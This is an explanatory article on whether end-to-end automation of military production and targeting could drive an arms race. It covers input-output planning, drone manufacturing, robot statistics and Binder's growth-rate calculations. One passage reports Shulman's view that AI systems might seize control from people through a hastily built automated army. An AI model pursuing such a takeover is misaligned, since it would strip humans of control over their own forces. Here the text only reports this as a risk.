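# Strategic competition in fully automated military production and targeting

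## What full automation from mine to target means, and where the argument comes from

In a military with end-to-end automation, machines would do all the work, from extracting raw materials to manufacturing weapons and choosing their targets. No country has such a system in late 2026, but parts of it exist. Driverless trucks haul ore at some mines, robots weld and assemble in many factories, and software proposes targets for officers to approve. A handful of researchers argue that a state that joined these parts together could outproduce every rival, and that fear of this will drive governments to build the full system. Their argument is still mostly reasoning about machines that nobody has built.

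### The chain and its three degrees of automation

An attack drone passes through all the stages. Mines supply the ore for its wiring and battery, and refineries turn the ore into usable metal. Other plants make the motors, cells and chips. An assembly line puts these together, trucks or aircraft carry the finished drone to a launch site, and the drone flies at something that a person or a program has picked out. The result then matters to the factory. If jamming brought down half of one batch, the next batch needs a different radio. In order:

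ore → refined materials → components → assembled weapons → delivery → targeting → battle results → back to the factory

Targeting has its own sequence, which armed forces call the kill chain: find a target, fix its position, track it, choose it for attack, strike it and assess the damage.

The mines and factories that produce the weapons also produce the robots, trucks and machine tools that do the work. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, pointed out that a fully automated production system can therefore, in principle, make copies of itself. Most of the large numbers in this debate are based on that observation.

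Automation comes in three degrees, and one military can be at a different degree at each stage from mine to target. At the lowest degree, machines assist people, as when a driver operates an excavator or a pilot steers a drone by radio. At the middle degree, machines do the work under human approval. For example, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, and a person decides whether to approve them. At the highest degree, no human is needed. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Industrial Age Capacity at Information Age Speed* (May, 2019), a proposal by a US Air Force major, uses much the same scale, from "machine-assisted" work through "supervised autonomy" to "fully autonomous" assembly lines.

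"No human is needed" describes what the machines can do. A government might still keep people in charge of a system that could run without them, and the number of people required depends on what they have to approve. A commander who approves a campaign makes one decision however many drones take part. An analyst who approves each strike can handle only so many in a day, so a tenfold larger arsenal needs roughly ten times as many analysts. Carl Shulman, the independent researcher whose interviews gave the argument its best-known form, makes this point about swarms of insect-sized drones, since nobody could supply a human operator for each of 100 billion machines.

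Reaching the highest degree at every stage probably takes artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, defines it as AI able to do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Gubrud's definition, almost thirty years older, covers systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples range from organizing a mine or a factory to planning a battle. AGI would do physical work, such as digging, through robots. Binder argues that industrial robot arms have had more force and precision than human arms for half a century but lacked a controller that could see and adapt. AGI could fill that role, because an AI that could do every remote job could also operate a robot.

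### Why workers have limited war production

A government at war can print money and requisition steel, but it has a limited number of adults to build weapons, fight, farm and run the railways. Gubrud put this point strongly, arguing that people, more than materials or technology, determine the scale of both industrial production and military operations.

The American build-up in the Second World War is the usual example of rapid industrial mobilisation, and it depended on a reserve of labour. War production rose from 2 per cent of total US output in 1939 to 10 per cent in 1941 and 40 per cent in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. Unemployment was still high from the Depression when the build-up began, so many of the new jobs could go to people who were out of work. Such a reserve can be used only once, and a state that enters a war with its people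 already employed has to take each new arms worker from another job.

Besides labour, tooling limited how quickly war production could grow. May quotes William Knudsen, the car executive who helped run American war production, as saying that the first year would be spent on tooling up and only the second on production. *Industrial Mobilization* adds that American planners had studied the problem throughout the interwar years, hoping to do better than in 1917, but failed to. Replacing workers with robots would not by itself remove the year of tooling, because robots need factories too.

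To work out how many workers and how much steel a given pile of weapons would take, American planners turned to the input-output table, an account of what each industry buys from every other industry to make its product. Wassily Leontief began building such tables for the United States at Harvard in 1932. His working assumption, as Kohli (2001), in *The Leontief-BLS partnership*, explains, was that an industry's purchases rise in step with its output:

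amount of product *i* used by industry *j* = *a*ᵢⱼ × output of industry *j*

The coefficient *a*ᵢⱼ is the quantity of *i* needed per unit of *j*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dollar's worth of tanks takes 50 cents of steel, and a dollar's worth of steel takes 20 cents of other steel. An order for $100 million of tanks needs $50 million of steel directly. Making steel also uses steel, so total steel output *s* must satisfy *s* = 50 + 0.2*s*, which gives $62.5 million. If every million dollars of steel takes 8 workers for a year and every million dollars of tanks takes 12, the order needs 500 steelworkers and 1,200 tank builders for a year. For hundreds of industries at once, the same calculation is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*, where *d* is the list of final orders, *A* the grid of coefficients, *I* the identity matrix and *x* the output each industry must produce.

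The US government first sought such answers in 1941, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics hired Leontief to study how demobilization would affect the economy. The Bureau's table for 1939 measured labour in employee-years, whereas his earlier tables had used dollars. Around 1944 the Bureau assembled a 20-sector table of Germany, partly from a confidential German census of production. The Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, used the table to guide efforts to cripple the German economy.

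Large military funding arrived after the war. The Air Force brought the Bureau's work into Project SCOOP, which used computation to plan training and procurement, and the Bureau assigned 50 to 75 people to build a table for 1947 with 450 separate industries. A UNIVAC computer that engineers were still assembling did the matrix inversion. Binder writes that war planners funded the tables to learn how fast industry could switch to making arms, which fits these years better than the origins Kohli describes. The Defense Department stopped funding the work in 1953, but the method stayed in use. In the early 1980s McCoy, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, built a model for the Pentagon that used input-output analysis to estimate what a mobilization would demand of industry.

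Binder has now applied the old planners' tables to an economy without workers. He replaces the labour requirement with robots and computer chips, which other industries in the tables can make. The supply of labour is then no longer fixed, because the economy can manufacture more of it, and Binder estimates that physical output could double roughly every year.

### From robot-built weapons to Shulman's interviews

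The idea that machines might build and direct an arsenal is older than the current wave of AI. Gubrud's paper dealt mainly with molecular nanotechnology, the hypothetical assembly of products atom by atom, but he thought AI alone could also produce arms factories and forces that run without people and obey an order to fight "without delay or resistance". He thought several powers would probably reach this point at about the same time, and did not expect one country to win by it. He worried about what these roughly equal powers would do to one another when each could multiply its forces quickly and a side that fell one doubling behind would be outnumbered two to one.

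Later proposals from inside the defence world were more modest and closer to engineering. In *The future of the military is robots building robots*, Martin and FitzGerald cited the F-22 fighter as a warning because it took 22 years to develop for a fleet of about 187 aircraft. They proposed using 3-D printers and robotic assembly lines to build unmanned aircraft with service lives of five to seven years, so that designs could change as threats did. In a crisis, the lines would run around the clock with fewer workers. May went further, proposing that the Defense Department own deployable factories and make weapons on demand, using AI, robotics and 3-D printing that he expected to be ready by 2040. He calculated that five pilots leading 15 drones could match a squadron of 20 piloted fighters.

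Neither proposal extends automation to mining, and May expected conventional suppliers to keep providing aircraft engines and some electronics. Both also keep people in command. They would save labour and time but leave the rest of the economy as it is. In Shulman's version, the whole economy changes, and military power changes with it.

Shulman set out the industrial half of the argument in June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the first part of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In his account, AI first automates AI research, which makes skilled thinking abundant and leaves physical labor scarce. Human workers fill the gap, with AI coaching them through phones and headsets. Car factories convert to making robots, as American civilian industry converted to making arms in the Second World War. Shulman estimates, based on the weight of machinery it produces, that today's car industry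 could make a billion human-sized robots a year. Once robots outnumber human workers, they build more factories and robots, and the stock doubles in months. Such rapid, compounding growth in physical output is known in the literature as an industrial explosion.

Patel's *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* adds the military half of the argument. Shulman said that a major power left out of such an expansion "would be helpless" against one that had gone through it, so governments that distrust each other would authorize first the robot industry and then the robot forces. He described this as a danger while discussing how AI systems might seize control from people, and he thinks a hastily built automated army is one way they could.

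Shulman gave his fullest statement in June 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. The most quoted line, from the podcast's written introduction, is that a country that delays risks being outpaced by rivals whose economies grow to 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of its own. Shulman's own figures are similar in scale. A robotic industry that doubles 12 times in a year ends the year 4,096 times larger, and a country one or two years behind such an opponent might find it "no contest". He adds that the gap could outlast the technological lead that caused it, because the first mover's machines could occupy unclaimed resources in the oceans and in space before a latecomer had equally good robots.

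How much weight these multiples can bear depends on the doubling time and on what the slower country does. If it never starts, any steady growth abroad produces a thousandfold gap eventually, after about ten doublings. If it starts late and then grows at the same pace, the gap settles at

2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling every month, a one-year delay leaves the leader 4,096 times as large, which is Shulman's figure. With Binder's doubling time of about a year, the same delay leaves the leader twice as large, and a thousandfold gap would take a ten-year delay. Shulman bases his faster rates on robot prices, the time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them, and the reproduction of organisms such as fruit flies and duckweed. He gave these rates as rough estimates in conversation, and they carry less weight than a calculation from industrial accounts.

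### The argument as five premises

Put in order, the case runs as follows.

1. Machines can do the work at every stage of the chain.
2. An economy in which they do so grows far faster than any in history.
3. The extra output becomes military power.
4. Governments see this coming and build such a system.
5. Countries that do not build one are outpaced, with lasting effect.

Each of these can fail separately. Automation may stall at one stage, such as chipmaking, while everything around it runs without people. Or machines may manage every task and still reproduce slowly. Rob Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours host, pointed out to Shulman that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to double, and that a whole industrial economy is very complicated. Shulman accepted the pattern but attributed much of it to the time animals spend finding food and, in humans, learning. A trained AI doesn't have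 to repeat its learning, because it can be copied in full onto each new computer.

Military output may also fail to decide wars. Patel raised Vietnam and Afghanistan, where poor forces with old weapons outlasted the United States. Shulman answered that American forces there could destroy any fixed position, but that legal and ethical limits kept them from suppressing the insurgents. He thinks AI surveillance would make suppressing them much easier. Nuclear weapons are a harder case. Shulman believes a large enough automated arsenal could disarm a nuclear state, whereas Gubrud thought a threatened state could delay this by enlarging and hiding its own arsenal.

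Governments have held back profitable technologies before, including nuclear power. Shulman replies that no country became militarily helpless because it lacked civilian reactors, though he also has "reasonable hope" that the great powers would agree to move more slowly than they could. The lead also may not last if rivals copy the technology early or develop it on their own.

Unlike the other four premises, the one about governments can come true even if the rest are false, because officials act on what they expect. Gubrud thought it implausible that any nation would ever gain a large one-sided advantage, but he still predicted an arms race, because each rival would fear that another might gain one and would want to prevent it.

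## How far mining and weapons manufacturing are automated

LUCAS (Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System) is a small American attack drone that carries a warhead and flies one way. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, modelled it on Iran's Shahed-136. It is attritable, meaning cheap enough to lose in large numbers, and about as simple as a long-range weapon can be. As of 2026, machines alone cannot yet produce even a weapon this simple. They do most of the physical work of refining the metals and making the chips, but people still wire, arm and test the drone, and repair the machines at every stage.

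### Ore, metal and magnets

Large open-pit mines are among the more automated workplaces in the chain. At Rio Tinto's iron-ore mines in Western Australia, driverless trucks carry ore from the digging face to the crusher and driverless trains take it to port, while controllers supervise from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Haulage is relatively easy to automate because the company owns the roads, keeps other traffic off them and repeats the same trip all day. Digging is harder because broken rock lies differently each time, and people still operate most excavators. They also load explosive into the blast holes, change tyres and repair hydraulics. Many smaller mines have no driverless equipment because only a fairly large fleet repays the cost of mapping, radio coverage and a control room.

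Refining comes closer to full automation. Material flows through the plant continuously, and software can open valves and adjust temperatures. Rare earths are refined this way. These metals are so alike chemically that separating them takes hundreds of successive tanks. Operators watch screens, take samples and step in when a reading drifts out of range. An aluminium smelter needs more workers because its carbon anodes burn away in about four weeks, and crews with cranes have to replace them.

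Neodymium, one of the rare earths, goes into the strongest permanent magnets. LUCAS burns petrol, so it needs these magnets mainly in the small actuators that move its control surfaces, while a battery-powered quadcopter also needs them in each of its motors. Magnet makers mill an alloy to fine powder, press it in a magnetic field, bake it solid, then grind, coat and magnetize the pieces. Machines perform each step, while workers load batches, inspect the pieces and keep the furnaces running. Machines can also wind a motor's copper coils if the order is large enough to justify the setup.

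China makes nearly all of these magnets. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Andreas Urbanski puts its share at 90 to 98 per cent. The International Energy Agency estimates that China made about 94 per cent of sintered magnets (the pressed and baked kind) in 2024. Urbanski adds that more than 80,000 components in some 1,900 American weapons systems depend directly on minerals that China controls.

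Automating factories elsewhere would not remove this dependence and would probably deepen it at first. A robot has a motor at almost every joint, and most of those motors contain magnets. According to Urbanski, stalled magnet shipments halted production of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, and nearly idled German car suppliers. A country that wanted to replace its factory workers with robots would first have to secure more magnets.

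### Batteries and chips

In a large battery plant, few people touch the cells. Machines coat, dry, cut and wind rolls of metal foil, and other machines fill the cells with electrolyte and charge them for the first time. Workers change the rolls, clear jams and look for the cause when too many cells fail. Workers may join cells into packs for small drones by hand at a bench, because designs change often and orders can be small.

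Chip plants are even more automated. Overhead vehicles carry silicon wafers in sealed pods from one machine to the next for weeks, partly because human skin and clothing shed particles that would ruin the wafers. Yet these plants still employ thousands of people. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, planned about 6,000 permanent jobs at its first three plants in Arizona, many of them for engineers who tune the process and technicians who service the equipment. The supply of equipment also limits chip production. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, and its specialists assemble them in small numbers and largely by hand. Most of the chips in a cheap drone are older types that many plants can make, but a drone that picks out its own targets needs better ones.

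Chipmaking is nearly automatic as long as nothing breaks or changes. To run it without people, a military would have to automate the work of service technicians, which varies from one fault to the next.

### The airframe, and what Machina has shown

Machina Labs, a Californian company founded in 2019, has made the best-documented attempt to build a weapons factory that a customer can reprogram. In November 2026 it received a $9 million Pentagon contract to prove that its robots can build LUCAS drones at remote locations, according to Altman (2026), in *LUCAS Drones To Be Built In Containerized Robotic Micro Factories*. Machina has to develop and qualify a metal airframe for a LUCAS-class drone, according to Singsit (2026), in *Machina to develop airframe for US Military’s LUCAS-class drones*. The engine, electronics and warhead have to come from elsewhere, so the job is narrower than Altman's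 title suggests.

A conventional plant stamps sheet metal between two heavy dies, which toolmakers cut for one part design. Machina's RoboCraftsman cell uses two robot arms on rails instead of dies. The arms push on a sheet held in a frame, a little at a time, until its shape matches the design file. According to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *How Machina Labs is reshaping defense manufacturing with AI-driven 7-axis robotics*, they can also change tools to trim the part, cut holes in it, heat-treat it and scan it for errors. Edward Mehr, the company's chief executive, said in the article that the same factory can make car parts in the morning and missile fuel tanks in the afternoon.

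Machina's method could shorten the tooling stage, which took up the first year of American rearmament in the Second World War. According to *USA będą produkować drony w ciężarówkach jeżdżących po drogach*, on the Polish technology site Geekweek, engineers enter the payload and range for LUCAS, AI agents generate dozens of variants, and simulations test them. The article also reports that one cell, which weighs more than 50 tonnes and packs into standard shipping containers, is planned to produce an airframe in two to five days for $15,000 to $40,000. The first two sites will be in the continental United States, and the company hopes to place later ones nearer the fighting, for instance in Kuwait. So far it has built a half-scale model and tested it at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

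Under those plans, a cell that never stopped would make only 73 to 183 airframes a year. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025, by Urbanski's count, and matching that would take roughly 270 to 690 cells. Mehr told Defense One's *Defense Business Brief* (2026) in August that Machina was building five cells a year but increasing the rate, and its workshop is preparing to make 30 to 35 a year. At the higher rate, the company would need between eight and 23 years to build enough cells. Price is also a difficulty, because the US military has put the cost of a complete LUCAS at about $35,000, and an airframe at the top of Machina's range would cost more than that.

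Staffing is a better measure of Machina's automation than output. Its next factory is to have 50 cells and about 150 human workers, which Mehr told Aerospace & Defense Technology is nearly as many as today's factories employ without robots. Output per worker may still rise. If all 50 cells made LUCAS airframes around the clock, the plant would make 24 to 61 a year per employee. Manufacturing engineers prepare the instructions for each part, technicians run the robots from a tablet-style screen, and other staff handle material and finish the parts. New employees need one to two months of training.

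Joining the pieces is still partly manual. When Machina Labs made a ring-shaped fuel tank, robots formed and trimmed the panels and people welded them by hand. Its brochure, *Machina Factory Overview*, lists forming, scanning, trimming and finishing among a cell's tasks, and lists welding and assembly under the two factories the company has yet to open.

Machina already manufactures parts on a smaller scale. One of its plants runs eight cells and makes hundreds of units per design, and the company supplies replacement panels and skin sections for military aircraft. Machina has also announced that Lockheed Martin gave it a contract to qualify an assembly for the JASSM cruise missile, its first product to reach this stage for any missile. During qualification, the buyer checks that a part is fit for service before regular production.

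Hadrian, another American automation company, is at an earlier stage. The U.S. Army's *Army accelerates advanced manufacturing with contracting award at Red River* announces the first phase of a Hadrian plant in Texarkana, Texas, which will make components for weapons, including small drones. Like Machina, Hadrian makes parts that others assemble.

### Explosive, assembly and testing

Some Ukrainian companies set up interceptor-drone factories abroad without their government's approval, and sold the drones without explosives or the expertise to operate them properly. Several governments have found that drones without warheads are of little use. Livingstone (2026), in *‘Infrastructure is the weapon’*, quotes President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on one European buyer that then asked Ukraine to send operators, which he refused to do.

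Manufacturers make explosives by chemical processing, melt or press them into warhead cases, and check the filling for cracks and voids. They have a strong reason to automate this work, because an accident can kill everyone in the room. Operators often run the most dangerous steps from behind a blast wall. Manufacturers have an equally strong reason to automate slowly, because a robot that grips a live fuze badly can destroy the production line.

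China's programme to automate ammunition production is the largest on public record, but the evidence for it is thin. American writers still repeat figures that Xu Zhigang, a lead scientist on the programme, gave around 2018. In SOFREP's version, *China turns to automation, set to triple ammo, bomb production*, nearly a quarter of China's ammunition factories had replaced most of their workers with machines that assemble rifle rounds, artillery shells and rockets about five times as fast as people. More advanced systems had started making guided bombs. More than 60 factories were to convert, so a quarter would be about 15. Production was supposed to triple within a few years.

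Those claims came from a man describing his own programme, and China publishes no ammunition output against which to check them. "Most of their workers" also implies that some workers remain. The hardest problem was reportedly getting raw materials to the machines quickly enough to keep them busy, a detail that is convincing because it does the programme no credit. Making one stage five times faster gains little if the stage before it does not speed up too.

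Cheap drones still need the most labour in final assembly, mainly because of wires and connectors. A robot can place a rigid bracket thousands of times without a mistake, but a cable bends differently each time the robot picks it up, and somebody has to feed it through a gap and feel the plug click into place. Car makers, with far larger production runs than any drone company, still have people fit most of their wiring. Drone designs also change within weeks in wartime, which favours human workers because they can learn a new layout in an afternoon.

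Ukraine shows how much this way of working can produce. Zelenskyy said in early 2026 that the country was making roughly 1,000 interceptor drones a day, through hundreds of vetted manufacturers kept dispersed so that no single strike could cripple supply. He added that Ukraine had the technical capacity to double that number but lacked the budget. Even in a country at war and short of soldiers, then, money limited small-drone production before assembly labor did, so robots would help there only if they made each drone cheaper.

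Several companies now offer drone factories that fit in a shipping container. Sensofusion, a Finnish firm, has built one that it describes as fully self-contained, but that applies only to the production equipment. Motors, chips, batteries and explosives still have to arrive by road, and the country that buys the container needs people who can arm, maintain and fly the drones. Livingstone reports that Ukrainian officials complain that foreign buyers want the hardware but underestimate the organization needed to support it.

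In January 2025, the American weapons company Anduril announced Arsenal-1, a plant near Columbus, Ohio, on which it planned to spend about $1 billion. It aimed to make tens of thousands of autonomous aircraft and other weapons there each year, and expected to hire more than 4,000 people over a decade. With 4,000 workers, an output of 40,000 weapons a year would be ten per worker. Anduril designs its weapons so that ordinary factory workers can assemble them from commercial parts with few special tools, which raises output but still relies on human workers. The company's figures are all targets, and the plant's production record is still too short to judge them by.

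Testing is also split between machines and people. Automatic rigs check circuit boards, and a scanner can compare an airframe with its design file to within a fraction of a millimetre. People run the engine, fly samples from each batch and investigate crashes. They also sign for the result, because an army that accepts a faulty warhead may lose its own soldiers, and its inspectors want a named person to be responsible.

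### Robots in China, the United States and Germany

Most of the machines in these factories are industrial robots, programmable arms bolted to the floor. Comparisons of national strength often start with how many each country installs. Urbanski reports that China installed 295,000 in 2024, the United States 32,200 and Germany 26,982. The American figure is slightly low, since IFR, the industry's association, counted 34,164 in its *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). The gap widened in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The table adds each country's robot density as IFR gave it before its latest update.

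| | Installed in 2024 | Installed in 2025 | Robots per 10,000 factory workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 295,000 | 354,000 | 166 |
| United States | 34,164 | almost 38,500 | 307 |
| Germany | 26,982 | under 25,000 | 449 |

China installs about nine times as many robots as the United States and took 59 per cent of the world's new ones in 2025, but it has only about half as many robots per factory worker as the United States. It had 2,027,000 robots at work in 2024, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025). Dividing that by its robot density gives a manufacturing workforce of roughly 120 million. China's capacity to make weapons in bulk therefore depends on very large numbers of both robots and people. Even South Korea, which leads the world with 1,066 robots per 10,000 employees in the November 2026 figures from IFR (2026), has more than nine workers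 for every robot.

China also makes a growing share of the robots it installs. Chinese suppliers sold 55 per cent of those installed in the country's factories in 2025. Domestic production matters more for the argument about self-expanding industry than the number of robots in use, because an economy that imports its robots cannot multiply them on its own.

Enthusiasts expect humanoid robots to take over the remaining manual jobs, since they could in principle work at a bench built for a person. Chinese companies made about 85 per cent of the humanoids sold in 2025, according to a Barclays estimate cited in Chan (2026), *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year*. Their share passed 97 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to industry data reported by GDN Online, and worldwide shipments more than tripled from a year earlier to about 19,100.

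Counts for single companies are less certain. Urbanski says the two market leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, each sold more than 5,000 robots in 2025, whereas TechNode's *China’s AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) puts Unitree at 4,200. These totals are far below the billion robots a year that Shulman expects a converted car industry to make. The research firm behind the 2026 figures forecasts about 60,000 for the whole year.

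Most existing humanoid robots do little work. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at the think tank New America, told Chan that they are fragile, expensive and dependent on orderly surroundings, and that most are for show. Many of China's orders for humanoids in 2025 came from state-owned enterprises, and the Chinese government warned of a bubble. Factories that already have robot arms may not need a machine with legs. But industrial and commercial customers took more than 70 per cent of shipments in the first half of 2026, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. This suggests that more buyers are trying to use humanoids for work, though it does not show that the robots are useful.

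### What present robots fail at, and the stages that still need people

Urbanski writes that AI robots "still fail nine out of ten everyday tasks", a figure sceptics often cite. It comes from Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gives a success rate of 12 per cent on household tasks. That rate is based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of 1,000 household activities, on which the best team completed 12.4 per cent of tasks in full, as eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* explains. Stanford HAI built BEHAVIOR as a virtual environment, so the test measured simulated robots in simulated homes.

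This makes the figure a weak guide to factories. It may understate what robots can do there, because a kitchen is far messier than a production line, where engineers can fix the position of every part. A robot that fails at tidying a house may still weld well. But the figure may also be too high, because the simulation leaves out slipping grippers, worn joints and dirty cameras. The same survey reports 89.4 per cent success on RLBench, a simulated test of shorter and more predictable manipulation tasks. Most of the difference between the two results probably comes from the length and variety of the tasks. If a job has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the whole job about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Factories avoid this problem by giving each robot a single step.

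That remedy fails wherever the work cannot be split into identical steps, so people are still needed all along the production chain. At the mine, they dig in mixed rock, charge blast holes and look after the vehicles. On the drone, they do the wiring and final assembly, then fit the live warhead and find out why a test flight failed. Wiring looks most likely to be automated first, since a designer can replace many loose cables with connections printed on a board. Handling live explosives will probably take longer, because engineers cannot let a robot learn from its mistakes with them.

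Repair is further from automation than any of the production stages, all of which depend on it. Breakdowns differ from one another, and technicians have to reach into machines designed for human arms. The American defence industry is short of such technicians. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon's head of industrial base policy, told Congress in September 2026 that the industry had as many as 400,000 unfilled jobs in the skilled trades and could have 2.5 million by 2030. Defense One reports that his department's response includes a $10 million grant for more than 9,000 scholarships, which the department advertises as a path to "AI-proof jobs".

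The least automated work is building the plant and installing its machines. Construction crews dig foundations, lay pipes and cables and put up the building, and fitters then install and adjust the machines until they produce good parts. Machina's cells can shorten the last step for sheet metal. Mehr says a cell can calibrate itself and start forming parts within a day of arriving, given firm ground and a power supply. A new refinery or chip plant takes thousands of workers years to build, each site is different, and no company has yet built one without those workers.

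## How fast an automated industrial base could grow

A fully automated economy could grow only as fast as its machines could make more machines. The Von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its net output. Binder estimates it at 0.56 to 0.79 a year for American industry, depending on how many hours the factories run. These are continuous rates, so at 0.79 output would grow 2.2-fold in a year. Across the range, output would double in roughly a year, whereas physical output in rich countries now takes decades to double.

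### Calculating the Von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table gives the materials that each industry uses up. To find a growth rate, an economist also needs to know how much equipment each industry must own and how fast it wears out. If *x* is the list of every industry's annual output, and all of it stays inside the economy, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

Here *Ax* is the goods that industries use up in production and *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment. *B* holds the stock of equipment needed per unit of annual output. An economy growing at rate *g* has to enlarge that stock by the same rate, which takes *gBx* of new equipment each year. Rearranging gives

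(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*

The grid of numbers on the left rescales *x* without changing its proportions. Mathematicians call such a list an eigenvector and the scaling factor its eigenvalue. Most eigenvectors would have some industry producing a negative amount, but the one with the largest eigenvalue does not. The fastest possible growth rate is therefore

*g* = 1 ÷ largest eigenvalue of (*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*B*

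A simple example is an invented economy that makes only machines and material. Making a machine takes 0.3 units of material, and making a unit of material uses up 0.1 machines. A factory must own 0.8 machines for each machine it produces per year, and 1.2 machines for each unit of material it produces per year. Five per cent of all machines wear out each year.

For every machine it builds in a year, this economy also has to make 0.3 units of material. Together these need 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 = 1.16 machines' worth of equipment. Of the one machine produced, the material industry uses up 0.03 and wear takes 0.058, which leaves 0.912 for expansion:

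*g* = 0.912 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 0.79 a year

Output doubles in a little under 11 months. If every factory needed twice as much equipment per unit of output, wear would rise too, and the growth rate would fall to 0.854 ÷ 2.32, or about 0.37 a year. Output would then take 1.9 years to double. Growth here depends far more on the amount of equipment per unit of output than on the materials.

An economy growing at its Von Neumann rate makes no weapons and nothing for people to consume. If the government in this example took a quarter of the surplus machines for its armed forces, growth would fall to 0.59 a year and the economy would take 14 months to double.

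### Binder's estimate for American industry

Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies the same calculation to 398 American industries. It takes the flows of goods from the official tables for 2017, the most recent set, and uses other government accounts for data on each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power stations that firms use but do not own. He assumes an economy with no foreign trade, in which AI can do every job and no other technology improves.

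He then added two industries, one making robots and one running data centres. In his main case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it runs almost nonstop. A server with eight AI chips costs $425,000, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 depends on an estimate that a computer needs about a million billion operations a second to match a human brain.

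If factories keep their present hours, the growth rate is 0.56 a year and output doubles in 1.2 years. If every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, and stops only for maintenance and similar needs, the rate is 0.79 and output doubles in ten and a half months. Longer hours raise the growth rate because each machine produces more, so the economy needs less equipment for the same output. If labour cost nothing, the rates would be only slightly higher, at 0.61 and 0.85.

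In Binder's figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lowers the growth rate for round-the-clock operation from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 10.5 to 18 months. That is a larger effect than he suggests in his later article for a general audience, where he writes that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. A tenfold increase is also small compared with the uncertainty about computing, because plausible estimates of the computation needed to do a brain's work span four orders of magnitude.

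The American rate is not unusual. Using coarser data for 18 rich countries and treating labour as free, Binder found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, after excluding Britain and Ireland because of faulty data. The average was 0.54, the same as the American rate calculated this way. He left out China because he could not find reliable data, but he expects a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour and less equipment.

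The next table gives his growth rates per year as he brings in further costs. Each row includes the ones above it.

| | Present hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at their main cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
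| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

### Ore, oil and building time

Metals are a minor obstacle to growth. Miners have already used the best copper ore, and the average grade has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. In an economy ten times larger, it would be near 0.15 per cent. At around 0.1 per cent, copper stops forming separate grains and is bound within ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But mining is a small part of what a growing economy needs, iron is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. Magnets would be harder to supply, because heat-resistant ones need dysprosium, a rare earth. In an economy five times larger, mining each tonne of dysprosium might take four times as much equipment.

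Oil would run short much earlier. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that doubling the capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and increasing it fivefold would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Coal would last for many more doublings, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that switched to electricity would grow more slowly, because power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. At the prices expected in 2030, the round-the-clock rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. The solar figure is optimistic, because four hours of storage would not power a grid through the night. Binder presents the 0.70 row in the table as covering the switch away from fossil fuels, but both rates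 are well below 0.70, so the row understates how much full electrification would slow growth.

Building time slows growth in a less obvious way. While a factory is under construction, the rest of the economy keeps expanding, so builders have to commit more resources in advance than they would in an economy that stood still. With a delay of τ years on all new equipment, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy

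*g* × e^(*g*τ) = rate without delays

In the hypothetical two-product economy, a six-month delay lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.59 per year. Binder allows six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Because materials arrive gradually during construction, a six-month delay corresponds to a building that takes a year to complete. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If Binder's delays apply to the economy running on solar power and batteries, its growth rate falls from 0.45 to roughly 0.40 per year, and it doubles every 1.7 years.

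Consumption makes the largest difference. Economists often calculate how much a society would choose to save from two numbers: ρ, which measures how heavily people discount the future, and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. The best growth rate is then

(*g* − ρ) ÷ η

With ρ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, values that reproduce Binder's figures, an economy that could grow at 0.59 per year instead grows at a little over 0.3 and doubles in about 2.2 years. Governments that fear each other might hold consumption down further, but they might also spend part of the savings on arms, which would slow growth as much as consumption would.

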